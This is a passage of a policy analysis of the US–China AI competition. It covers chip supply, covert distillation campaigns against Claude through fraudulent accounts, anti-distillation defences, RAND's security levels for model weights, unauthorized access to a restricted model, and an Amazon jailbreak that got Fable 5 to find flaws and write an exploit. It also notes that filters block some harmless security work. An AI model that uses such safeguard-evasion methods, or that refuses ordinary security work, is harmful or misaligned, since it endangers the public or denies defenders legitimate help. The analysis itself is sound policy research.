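Electricity could still shorten the lead. Cheap power makes it affordable for China to run its less efficient chips. Nvidia's latest are about 2.5 times as efficient, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. A power shortage in the United States could also leave American companies with chips they cannot switch on.

The argument from data is the weakest of the three. China's government collects a great deal of data on its citizens, but surveillance footage does little to teach a model to write software, though it may improve a face-recognition system. Qian explains that raw data is useful mainly for pre-training, where developers in both countries rely on much the same, mostly Western, internet. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and apps such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Post-training requires specialised tasks and ways of grading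 them, and the Chinese industry that produces these is at a very early stage.

### Efficiency and Chinese chips

A stronger argument against a lasting lead is that Chinese developers are learning to do more with less computing power. Z.ai claims its new GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, matches models with two to three trillion. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to changes in the model's architecture. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

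However, efficient methods help Chinese developers catch up only if American companies cannot use them too. Chinese developers publish many of their efficient methods, and a company with far more chips can apply them on a larger scale. Efficiency still reduces the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability, including a dangerous one, so Chinese developers can reach that level sooner even if the American lead stays the same.

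Controls may also speed up the development of alternatives to American technology. Jin and colleagues found that, around major American policy announcements, developers made more copies of China-associated open-source AI projects to build on. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. This is a correlation, and China's government had already made technological self-reliance a priority in its five-year plans before 2022. The controls have probably strengthened a policy that China would have pursued anyway.

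The evidence on whether Chinese chips can train frontier models is mixed. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Yet JPMorganChase writes that DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on Huawei chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is now moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA platform to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

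DeepSeek's move could have a lasting effect because software is one of Huawei's main weaknesses. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which developers find faults, Huawei fixes them, and the better software attracts more developers. Huawei has also brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to ServerNews. Better software and earlier designs would let China get more out of its small supply of chips, but they would not fix the memory shortage.

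Chinese companies disagree about how much the controls hurt. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that domestic chip firms had largely overcome the controls, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that in January 2026 other Chinese technology leaders were publicly lowering expectations because of the gap in computing power. The insider who described Moonshot's plans said that the capacity available in China could not replace what the company rents abroad. The insider's account is the better guide to present conditions, because Moonshot has to train models on the computing power it can get, while Huawei has chips to sell.

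The long-term outlook is less certain. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, when China may have its own advanced lithography machines and American companies may run short of power. Epoch AI's forecasts extend only to 2030, so they do not rule this out.

### When AI speeds up AI research

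American companies could also extend their lead by using AI to develop better AI. Qian calls this recursive self-improvement and lists it among the usual proposals for widening the gap. The company with the best model gets the best help with its research, and a company with more chips can test more of the resulting ideas. As AI makes ideas and code easier to produce, progress is limited more by the chips needed for experiments, which favours American companies.

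Chinese developers would also benefit from AI that speeds up research, since they can use their own models and, where they can get access, American ones. There seems to be no public measurement of how much AI speeds up research in each country, so its effect on the American lead is speculative.

A growing lead could also be hard to see in the usual figures, which measure the lag in months. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind, and AI then makes research 50% faster at American companies and 30% faster at Chinese ones. After a year, the Americans have done 18 months' worth of research at the old pace and the Chinese 15.6, so the gap has grown from 7 to 9.4 months' worth. But at their new pace, American companies do 9.4 months' worth of research in 6.3 months. The measured lag would therefore fall from seven months to 6.3, even though the difference in ability had grown by a third.

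### What to look for in 2027

Several developments in 2027 should show whether the shortage of chips is lengthening the lead.

| Development | Evidence for a lasting lead | Evidence for catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Kimi K4 | Mid-2027 or later | Early 2027, six months or so after Kimi K3 |
| CAISI's estimate of the lag | Clearly more than eight months | Clearly less than six months |
| Huawei's output | Close to 1% of Nvidia's as the stockpiled memory runs out | More than 6% of Nvidia's |
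| Training on Chinese chips | Developers keep looking for Nvidia chips abroad | A developer documents a frontier-level run on Ascend chips alone |

Test results will be more informative than release dates. Moonshot could release Kimi K4 on schedule even if it is only slightly better than Kimi K3, or delay a very good model for commercial reasons. Models released in early 2027 will also owe much to computing power that their developers rented before the new rule. If Chinese models fall behind, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the shortage of chips and how much from the defences against distillation, because American companies and the government tightened chip restrictions and those defences in the same autumn. The clearest comparison may be between DeepSeek and Moonshot, which depends on rented Nvidia chips. If Moonshot falls behind while DeepSeek keeps pace on Ascend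 chips, the rental rule is a likely cause.

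## Independent reproduction and distillation

A chip shortage slows a follower but does not stop it. Without breaking into anyone's computers, a developer can catch up by doing its own research, by using published methods and waiting for training to get cheaper, or by distillation. The leading Chinese developers use all three. American companies can obstruct distillation but can do little about Chinese research or the falling price of training, so how much they can slow the catch-up depends on how much of it comes from distillation.

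### Why the second model costs less than the first

The first company to build a new ability into a model also pays for the failed experiments. Once it releases the model, competitors know the ability is possible and can often guess what kind of training produced it.

Training also gets cheaper for everyone. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, which produce performance p = f_a(b). Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so the same money buys more performance every year. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, a drop of about threefold a year.

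Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this trend. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the leader also improves.

Suppose that efficiency triples every year, the leader spends $1 billion on each new model and the follower spends $100 million.

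| Year | Cost of matching the leader's first model | What the leader's new model would have cost in year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 million | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $3 billion |
| 2 | $111 million | $9 billion |
| 3 | $37 million | $27 billion |

The follower can afford the leader's first model once costs have fallen tenfold, which takes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. By then the leader is training a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. The first model's abilities have spread to the follower, but the follower remains about 2.1 years behind as long as neither budget changes.

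In reality, budgets grow. If both developers increase their computing power by the same factor s each year, algorithms become g times as efficient each year, and the leader has R times as much computing power, then

lag = ln R / ln (g × s) years.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010, so s is 4. They also cite a finding that the computing power needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months, so g is about 2.5. For the 16-fold American advantage that IFP estimates, the formula gives a lag of ln 16 / ln 10 years, or just over 14 months. That is close to IFP's own figure of 13 months, although image recognition is only a rough guide to language models. CAISI and Epoch AI measure lags of four to eight months, so something besides the fall in computing power needed is helping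 Chinese developers.

The model has exceptions that matter for misuse. When a task is almost solved, the leader gains very little from spending more, and followers catch up. For example, software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better version. Writing convincing social media posts is probably closer to being solved than breaking into a defended network.

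Secrecy slows the spread of methods. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, unpublished advances spread only through leaks, employees who change companies and independent discovery.

### What Chinese developers do themselves

Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that distillation is not the major reason Chinese developers keep up. His example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but much more post-training. Z.ai attributes the improvement to more computing power and a larger, more varied set of training environments, which are automatically graded tasks that a model practises. Lambert points out that nobody can simply distil these environments, or the infrastructure and algorithms needed to use them.

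Z.ai also has long experience. Researchers at Tsinghua University, which has close ties to Z.ai, released the first GLM model in March 2021, and a version with 130 billion weights followed in August 2022, before ChatGPT. Lambert thinks Z.ai probably gets more out of its computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

Lambert has heard from many sources that Chinese developers also buy training environments from American data companies, possibly the same environments that leading American developers use. He considers the size of this trade very uncertain. If it is large, some of the catch-up comes from ordinary purchases that defences against distillation would not stop.

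### What distillation copies well and badly

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that imitates it the student. The student learns best what appears often in the teacher's answers, such as their style and the usual solutions to common tasks.

Transcripts of the teacher model's reasoning are more useful for distillation than its final answers because they show how it divided up hard problems and corrected its mistakes. Anthropic calls these transcripts the most valuable data for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

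The teacher model can also help with training that is not imitation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades from an American model as the reward in its own reinforcement learning, so Lambert's contrast between distillation and reinforcement learning is too sharp.

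Distillation works poorly for capabilities that rarely appear in the teacher's outputs. If the teacher refuses a kind of request, the student gets no examples of a good answer. Long tasks are also difficult to copy. A student trained only on the teacher's successful runs gets little training in recovering from its own mistakes, which can accumulate over hundreds of steps. A much smaller student may also lack the capacity to store the teacher's knowledge.

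However, a student model can improve at subjects that the copied answers barely mention, because better reasoning helps with nearly everything. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation helped models gain dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic describes this result only in general terms, so the size of the effect is unclear.

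### Does distillation explain Kimi K3's weak exploits?

The development of GLM-5.3 partly supports the conjecture in The Decoder that Kimi K3 is weak at exploits because Claude's filters kept advanced hacking out of its training data. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to collect hacking solutions from Claude Fable while preparing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Z.ai then turned to another American company's leading model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. GLM-5.3 later came much closer than Kimi K3 to the best American models at developing exploits. If Anthropic's account is right, some of what looked like GLM-5.3's own practice on security tasks was imitation of an American model.

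Filters on the teacher can therefore limit what a student learns, but this explains Kimi K3 less well. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve Kimi K3. Fable 5 had come out only a month before Kimi K3, which left little time for distillation. Anthropic reports that Moonshot used mainly Opus models, and it describes only one attempt to distill Fable, by Z.ai. Anthropic's experiments also suggest that Kimi K3 should have gained some hacking ability from Claude's answers on other subjects.

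Kimi K3's score of 32% on ExploitBench has a simpler explanation. GPT-5.5, which is stronger in general, scored only 41%, and a model a few months behind would probably score about as much as Kimi K3 whether or not its developer had used distillation. Filters may have made Kimi K3 somewhat weaker at hacking, but its score can be explained without them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

OpenAI's complaint is older than Anthropic's. Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after R1 came out, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Mahmood's written testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party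 notes that OpenAI also sent the committee a memo in February 2026. That month, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* noted that American companies such as OpenAI had not explained their accusations in detail.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed the campaigns to the companies based on internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, observations from other firms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

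In a June letter to American lawmakers, described by Lawfare, Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September report raised Alibaba's figure and added figures for other developers. The daily averages below are calculated from the report's totals.

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | Period covered in September | Average per day |
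|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | None reported | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
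| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | | |

These totals overstate the amount of training data. Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their models' work. Moonshot saved at least part of these exchanges for training, but the rest only served customers. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up transcripts it had already collected. Some of the growth since February may also be due to Anthropic getting better at detecting these exchanges.

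### What the US government has done

Kratsios made the accusation official in April 2026. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his memo, which describes "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" used to extract capabilities from American models. The government promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate their defences, according to PC Gamer. TechRadar reports that the State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that any of this would worry Chinese developers.

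In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listing the American models each one targeted. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies also point out that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million figure for training costs leaves out what it spent on distilled data.

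The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese state's role. They write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is much weaker than claiming that Beijing ordered them. Their findings closely resemble earlier allegations by American companies. If the agencies relied on those companies' records, the advisory does not independently confirm the allegations.

### Denials and interests

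The accused companies have said little in public. None of the six replied to The Next Web, and Alibaba did not respond when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked about Anthropic's June letter. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation.

Chinese officials have been more outspoken. PC Gamer reports that the embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander". *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026) reports that Beijing threatened to retaliate after the September accusations.

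The Global Times article, by Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, gives the fullest counterargument. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal technique. Its complaint concerns covert copying through fraudulent accounts, which Tian's argument does not address. (In September Anthropic accused SenseTime too, of training on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors.)

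Anthropic has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls on chips. It argues that distillation strengthens the case for those controls, since large-scale copying requires advanced chips. But it also describes distillation as a way to acquire abilities at a fraction of the usual cost. If so, tighter controls would increase the incentive to distill by making chips scarcer.

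Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's records, so they have to take its exact counts on trust. The general accusation has broader support. Google has also documented attempts to extract abilities from its Gemini models, according to Just Security, and no accused company seems to have published evidence against the detailed claims about it. Large-scale distillation therefore very likely took place. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to find out how much it helped before they restrict AI models further.

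### The defences of autumn 2026

In August, Lambert wondered why American companies were asking the government for help instead of fixing their own services faster. Anthropic introduced several defences in the following weeks.

Most of Anthropic's measures against distillation protect Claude's reasoning. Users now see a summary instead of the full text, and newer models limit what an account can do with the protected original. A filter also looks for attempts to extract the reasoning. When Anthropic suspects that someone is reselling access or connecting from a country it does not serve, it can require proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. Since 24 September it has also charged for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts expensive, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains.

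Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that these methods cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99%. If a campaign as large as Alibaba's shrank by 90%, about 15 million exchanges would remain, nearly as many as in all three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February combined. A 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million. These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic measured the amount of extracted reasoning, not the number of exchanges.

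Nobody has audited the estimate, and KultureGeek points out that it covers only Anthropic's platform. Developers may have moved to other companies' models, as Z.ai did when Fable's safeguards hindered it. American companies' protection against distillation therefore depends partly on whichever of them has the weakest defences.

The defences also have drawbacks. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic has turned away significant revenue and reports that its filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that companies have to balance preventing misuse against easy access to their products. The September advisory recommends secretly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers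 without knowing why.

There are early signs that the defences are slowing Chinese developers. Insiders partly blamed the defences for the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, and Tom's Hardware cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek is struggling with them too. Both accounts are second-hand. It is also hard to judge the defences by the models that Chinese companies released in October and November, because the companies could have collected the data before the defences were in place.

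### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation

If distillation halves the lag, as IFP estimates, it helps a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power as much as quadrupling its chips would. But half is better treated as an upper limit, because the reduction IFP attributes to distillation also includes the effects of more efficient methods, purchased training environments and faster releases.

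The amount of copying also does not correspond to the quality of the models. Alibaba had by far the most exchanges in Anthropic's September report, but Moonshot and Z.ai have produced stronger models with far fewer. MiniMax led the February count but has not become one of the leading Chinese developers. If distillation were the main cause of progress, the developers that used it most should have better models. The comparison is imperfect because the counts cover different periods and include only exchanges with Claude.

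The total rose from 16 million exchanges in February's report to about 190 million in September's, but the measured Chinese lag did not shrink to match. Extra copying may bring diminishing returns. It may also have kept the lag from growing as the American advantage in chips increased.

Still, companies would hardly run thousands of fraudulent accounts if distillation were useless, and MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day shows how much it valued the latest answers. Anthropic also found in its own research that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected could significantly improve coding, reasoning and tool use. Distillation probably shortens the lag by a few months, mostly in such skills, and explains less than half of the catch-up. If American companies stopped it completely, Chinese developers would fall further behind but keep improving.

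### Whether a copier can overtake

A developer that only imitates an American model cannot get far past it. The developer has to wait for the model's release, collect its answers and train on them, while the American company is already working on the next model.

But every leading Chinese developer does more than imitate. A student model can start from copied reasoning and then improve through reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, where the teacher model's ability no longer limits it. It can also combine the strengths of several teachers. The Next Web reports that the September advisory accuses DeepSeek of copying from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models. A developer can also use an American model as a research assistant. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and study new model architectures, which could lead to methods that Anthropic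 does not have.

To overtake its American competitors, a Chinese developer would need to advance its own research faster than they do, with far fewer chips for experiments. Distillation makes this slightly easier because it frees computing power for experiments. But distillation alone cannot produce a lead, and a developer that relies on it will slow down whenever American companies release less.

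Restricted releases already have this effect. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the public. A foreign developer that wants their most dangerous abilities has to develop them independently, copy what it can from weaker public models, or get hold of the restricted models.

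## Theft of model weights and access to restricted models

Stealing a restricted model's weights does more damage than gaining access to the model in any other way. A full copy has all the original's abilities, and the thief can run it without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. Independent research and distillation take months and usually produce a weaker model, while theft closes the gap with the stolen model as soon as the copying finishes.

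### What a stolen copy is worth

Trained weights are the product of data, experiments and an enormous amount of computing. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Its report on securing model weights lists only two other things a thief would need to use stolen weights: chips and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations in which the weights are used. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights file.

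Running a single copy of a stolen model takes few chips. American companies do not publish the size of their best models, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has three trillion weights, is a rough guide. At one byte per weight, the file takes up three terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 38 of them could hold the weights, and a working system would need somewhat more. ChinaTalk estimates that China has at least 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A chip shortage would therefore hinder a company that wanted to offer the stolen model to millions of users, but it would hardly affect an intelligence service that wanted it for hacking. Much poorer states could probably get a few dozen chips too.

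The thief would still lack the methods for building the next model, because the file does not include the training data, the graded practice tasks or the lessons of failed experiments. When the American company releases a better model, the thief falls behind again unless it steals that one too. In the meantime, the thief can train the copy further, remove its refusals and use it to train other models. Anthropic's defences against distillation would be useless against someone who ran Claude privately and could read all of its reasoning.

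A thief who took only the weights would also lack the software around the model. Hacktron's test of GPT-5.5 suggests that this loss could be large at first, but writing new software is much easier than training a frontier model.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report provides the standard framework for discussing how well a company protects its weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of attack, including stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The researchers divided attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

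| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tightly controlled access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
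| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much priority a state gives to stealing the weights. The most capable states can carry out more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful. A model that could break into hardened networks might well be one of those few targets.

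Model weights are so large that limiting outgoing data can greatly slow their theft. Three terabytes of weights take 40 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits per second. If hardware restricts output to one megabyte per second, copying takes about 35 days, which gives the company much more time to notice. Because text is compact, this limit would still allow roughly 250,000 tokens per second, enough for many users. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits very useful and easy to combine with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

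They disagreed even more about what would stop a state. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that developing the most advanced protections could take about five years.

AI has changed the threat since then. RAND's higher levels assume that attackers know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, which in 2024 was mostly an advantage of states. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos Preview, on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). A criminal group with a similar model could attempt operations that once required an intelligence agency. But AI companies get the best models first and can use them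 to find and fix flaws in their own systems, so it is unclear whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

### How secure the companies are

Companies say little about which security level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most frontier developers are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few may have started on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after April 2026, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. Both are outsiders' estimates, not audits. If they are right, the companies can expect to stop criminals and most insiders, but not the leading state hackers.

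The companies' published plans have probably been more ambitious than their practice. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post that predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, quotes the company's promise of a future standard that "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". The post calls Anthropic the only company that aimed to protect its weights from states, but expresses doubt that it was on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind planned for SL4 at most, and only for far more advanced AI. These were goals for future models, so they do not show that any company's weights are safe from states now.

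In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of detailed requirements for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Companies can now build towards a written standard, but new data centres and secure hardware take years. Another RAND report lists competitive pressure among the problems with relying on voluntary commitments. A company that spends heavily on security pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to the public.

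### Thefts and leaks so far

No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The best-documented theft involved other secrets. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took thousands of pages of confidential information for the benefit of China. FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) calls the verdict the department's first conviction of this kind.

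Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026) reports that the documents Ding stole covered Google's AI chips and networking technology. They could help someone build a computing system for AI, but they would not provide a working model. FDD writes that he stole on behalf of the Chinese government, whereas Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he wanted to build a startup in China. Both accounts can be true, because a person can commit economic espionage by knowingly benefiting a foreign government without taking orders from it. The case shows that an insider can take valuable AI secrets from a company with a large security team, but it isn't evidence that Beijing has obtained any company's model weights.

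Other incidents also fall short of state theft. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. RAND counts one certain and one arguable case in which the weights of a model among the most capable of its time leaked permanently, and cites reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. No state is known to have been behind either leak.

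The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has occurred. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undetected for years, and several national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. The distillation campaigns are better evidence that Chinese companies don't have stolen weights, since Alibaba would have had little reason to query Claude on such a scale if it already had the model's weights. However, a Chinese intelligence service could hold a stolen model without sharing it with Alibaba.

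### Restricted release and the Mythos Preview breach

A company can also limit who may use a dangerous model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to about 40 large technology firms so that they could fix flaws before attackers exploited them, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. This hinders distillation but does less to prevent theft, since the weights are still on servers connected to outside networks.

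Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview, a restricted model, regularly since the day Anthropic announced it two weeks earlier. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access to systems that Anthropic reserved for its vendors. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed where to find the model from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

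The users apparently did no harm. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they tried the model on innocent tasks such as building simple websites, and that their source claimed they could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic told reporters it had no indication of activity beyond the vendor's environment. Nothing suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

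But a state hacking group could have used the same method and would have had far more reason to hide it. Hobbyists had one of the world's best hacking tools for two weeks, and the public learned of it because a source told a journalist. An intruder can get in through any contractor or partner with access, so the security of a restricted release depends on the least careful of them.

OpenAI applied a narrower restriction to GPT-6 Astra in September. Paying customers can use the model, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI lets only a small group of testers use the full cyber functions. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models divide access in a similar way. This keeps most of the model's commercial value, but anyone with an account could gain access to the dangerous hacking abilities through one successful jailbreak (a technique for getting past safeguards).

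### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5

That possibility led to the suspension of June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both models. In response, Anthropic shut them down for every customer in the world, although the controls did not require it to cut off Americans.

In a letter dated 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign national, wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

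Lutnick's letter cited a rule on exports that could serve the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but it did not explain the danger. RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak, and that the White House worried about Chinese access to Mythos 5. Anthropic confirms that Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

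Anthropic disputed that this justified the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. In later tests, Anthropic found that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deny China any capability that Amazon demonstrated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government did not publish its own evidence. Officials may also have feared that someone would find a broader jailbreak, which Anthropic's tests cannot rule out.

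On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown, with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In return, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on future releases. The Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that June at the government's request.

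The order's legal basis was doubtful. Export rules restrict the "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department could reply that users can extract the model's abilities through distillation. But its rules do not treat sharing compiled software with foreigners in the United States as an export, even though people can reverse-engineer it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 supported the view that remote use of software is not an export. Handing the weights themselves to a foreigner, however, probably does count as releasing technology. A customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada sued over the order on 23 June.

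### What secrecy and restriction cost

Strong security slows the research that produces the lead. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than lower levels would. At SL5, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. Some of RAND's experts wanted to let at most a few dozen people work directly with the weights, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A ban on foreign staff like the one in June would slow research further, because American developers employ many researchers from abroad.

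If stricter security slowed a company's research by 10%, the company would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year, or a fifth of a six-month lead. If the lead were all that mattered, the measures would be worthwhile only if they reduced the chance of a theft that year by more than 20 percentage points. The threshold is lower for the most dangerous models, because a theft could also enable attacks that do harm regardless of who leads. The 10% figure is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how much SL4 or SL5 would slow a frontier developer.

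Restrictions also hinder people who would use the models for defence. Fable 5's filters deliberately block some harmless security work, and the filter added in June flags ordinary coding and debugging more often. A hospital or water company outside the group of trusted partners therefore gets less help finding its own security flaws than the largest technology firms.

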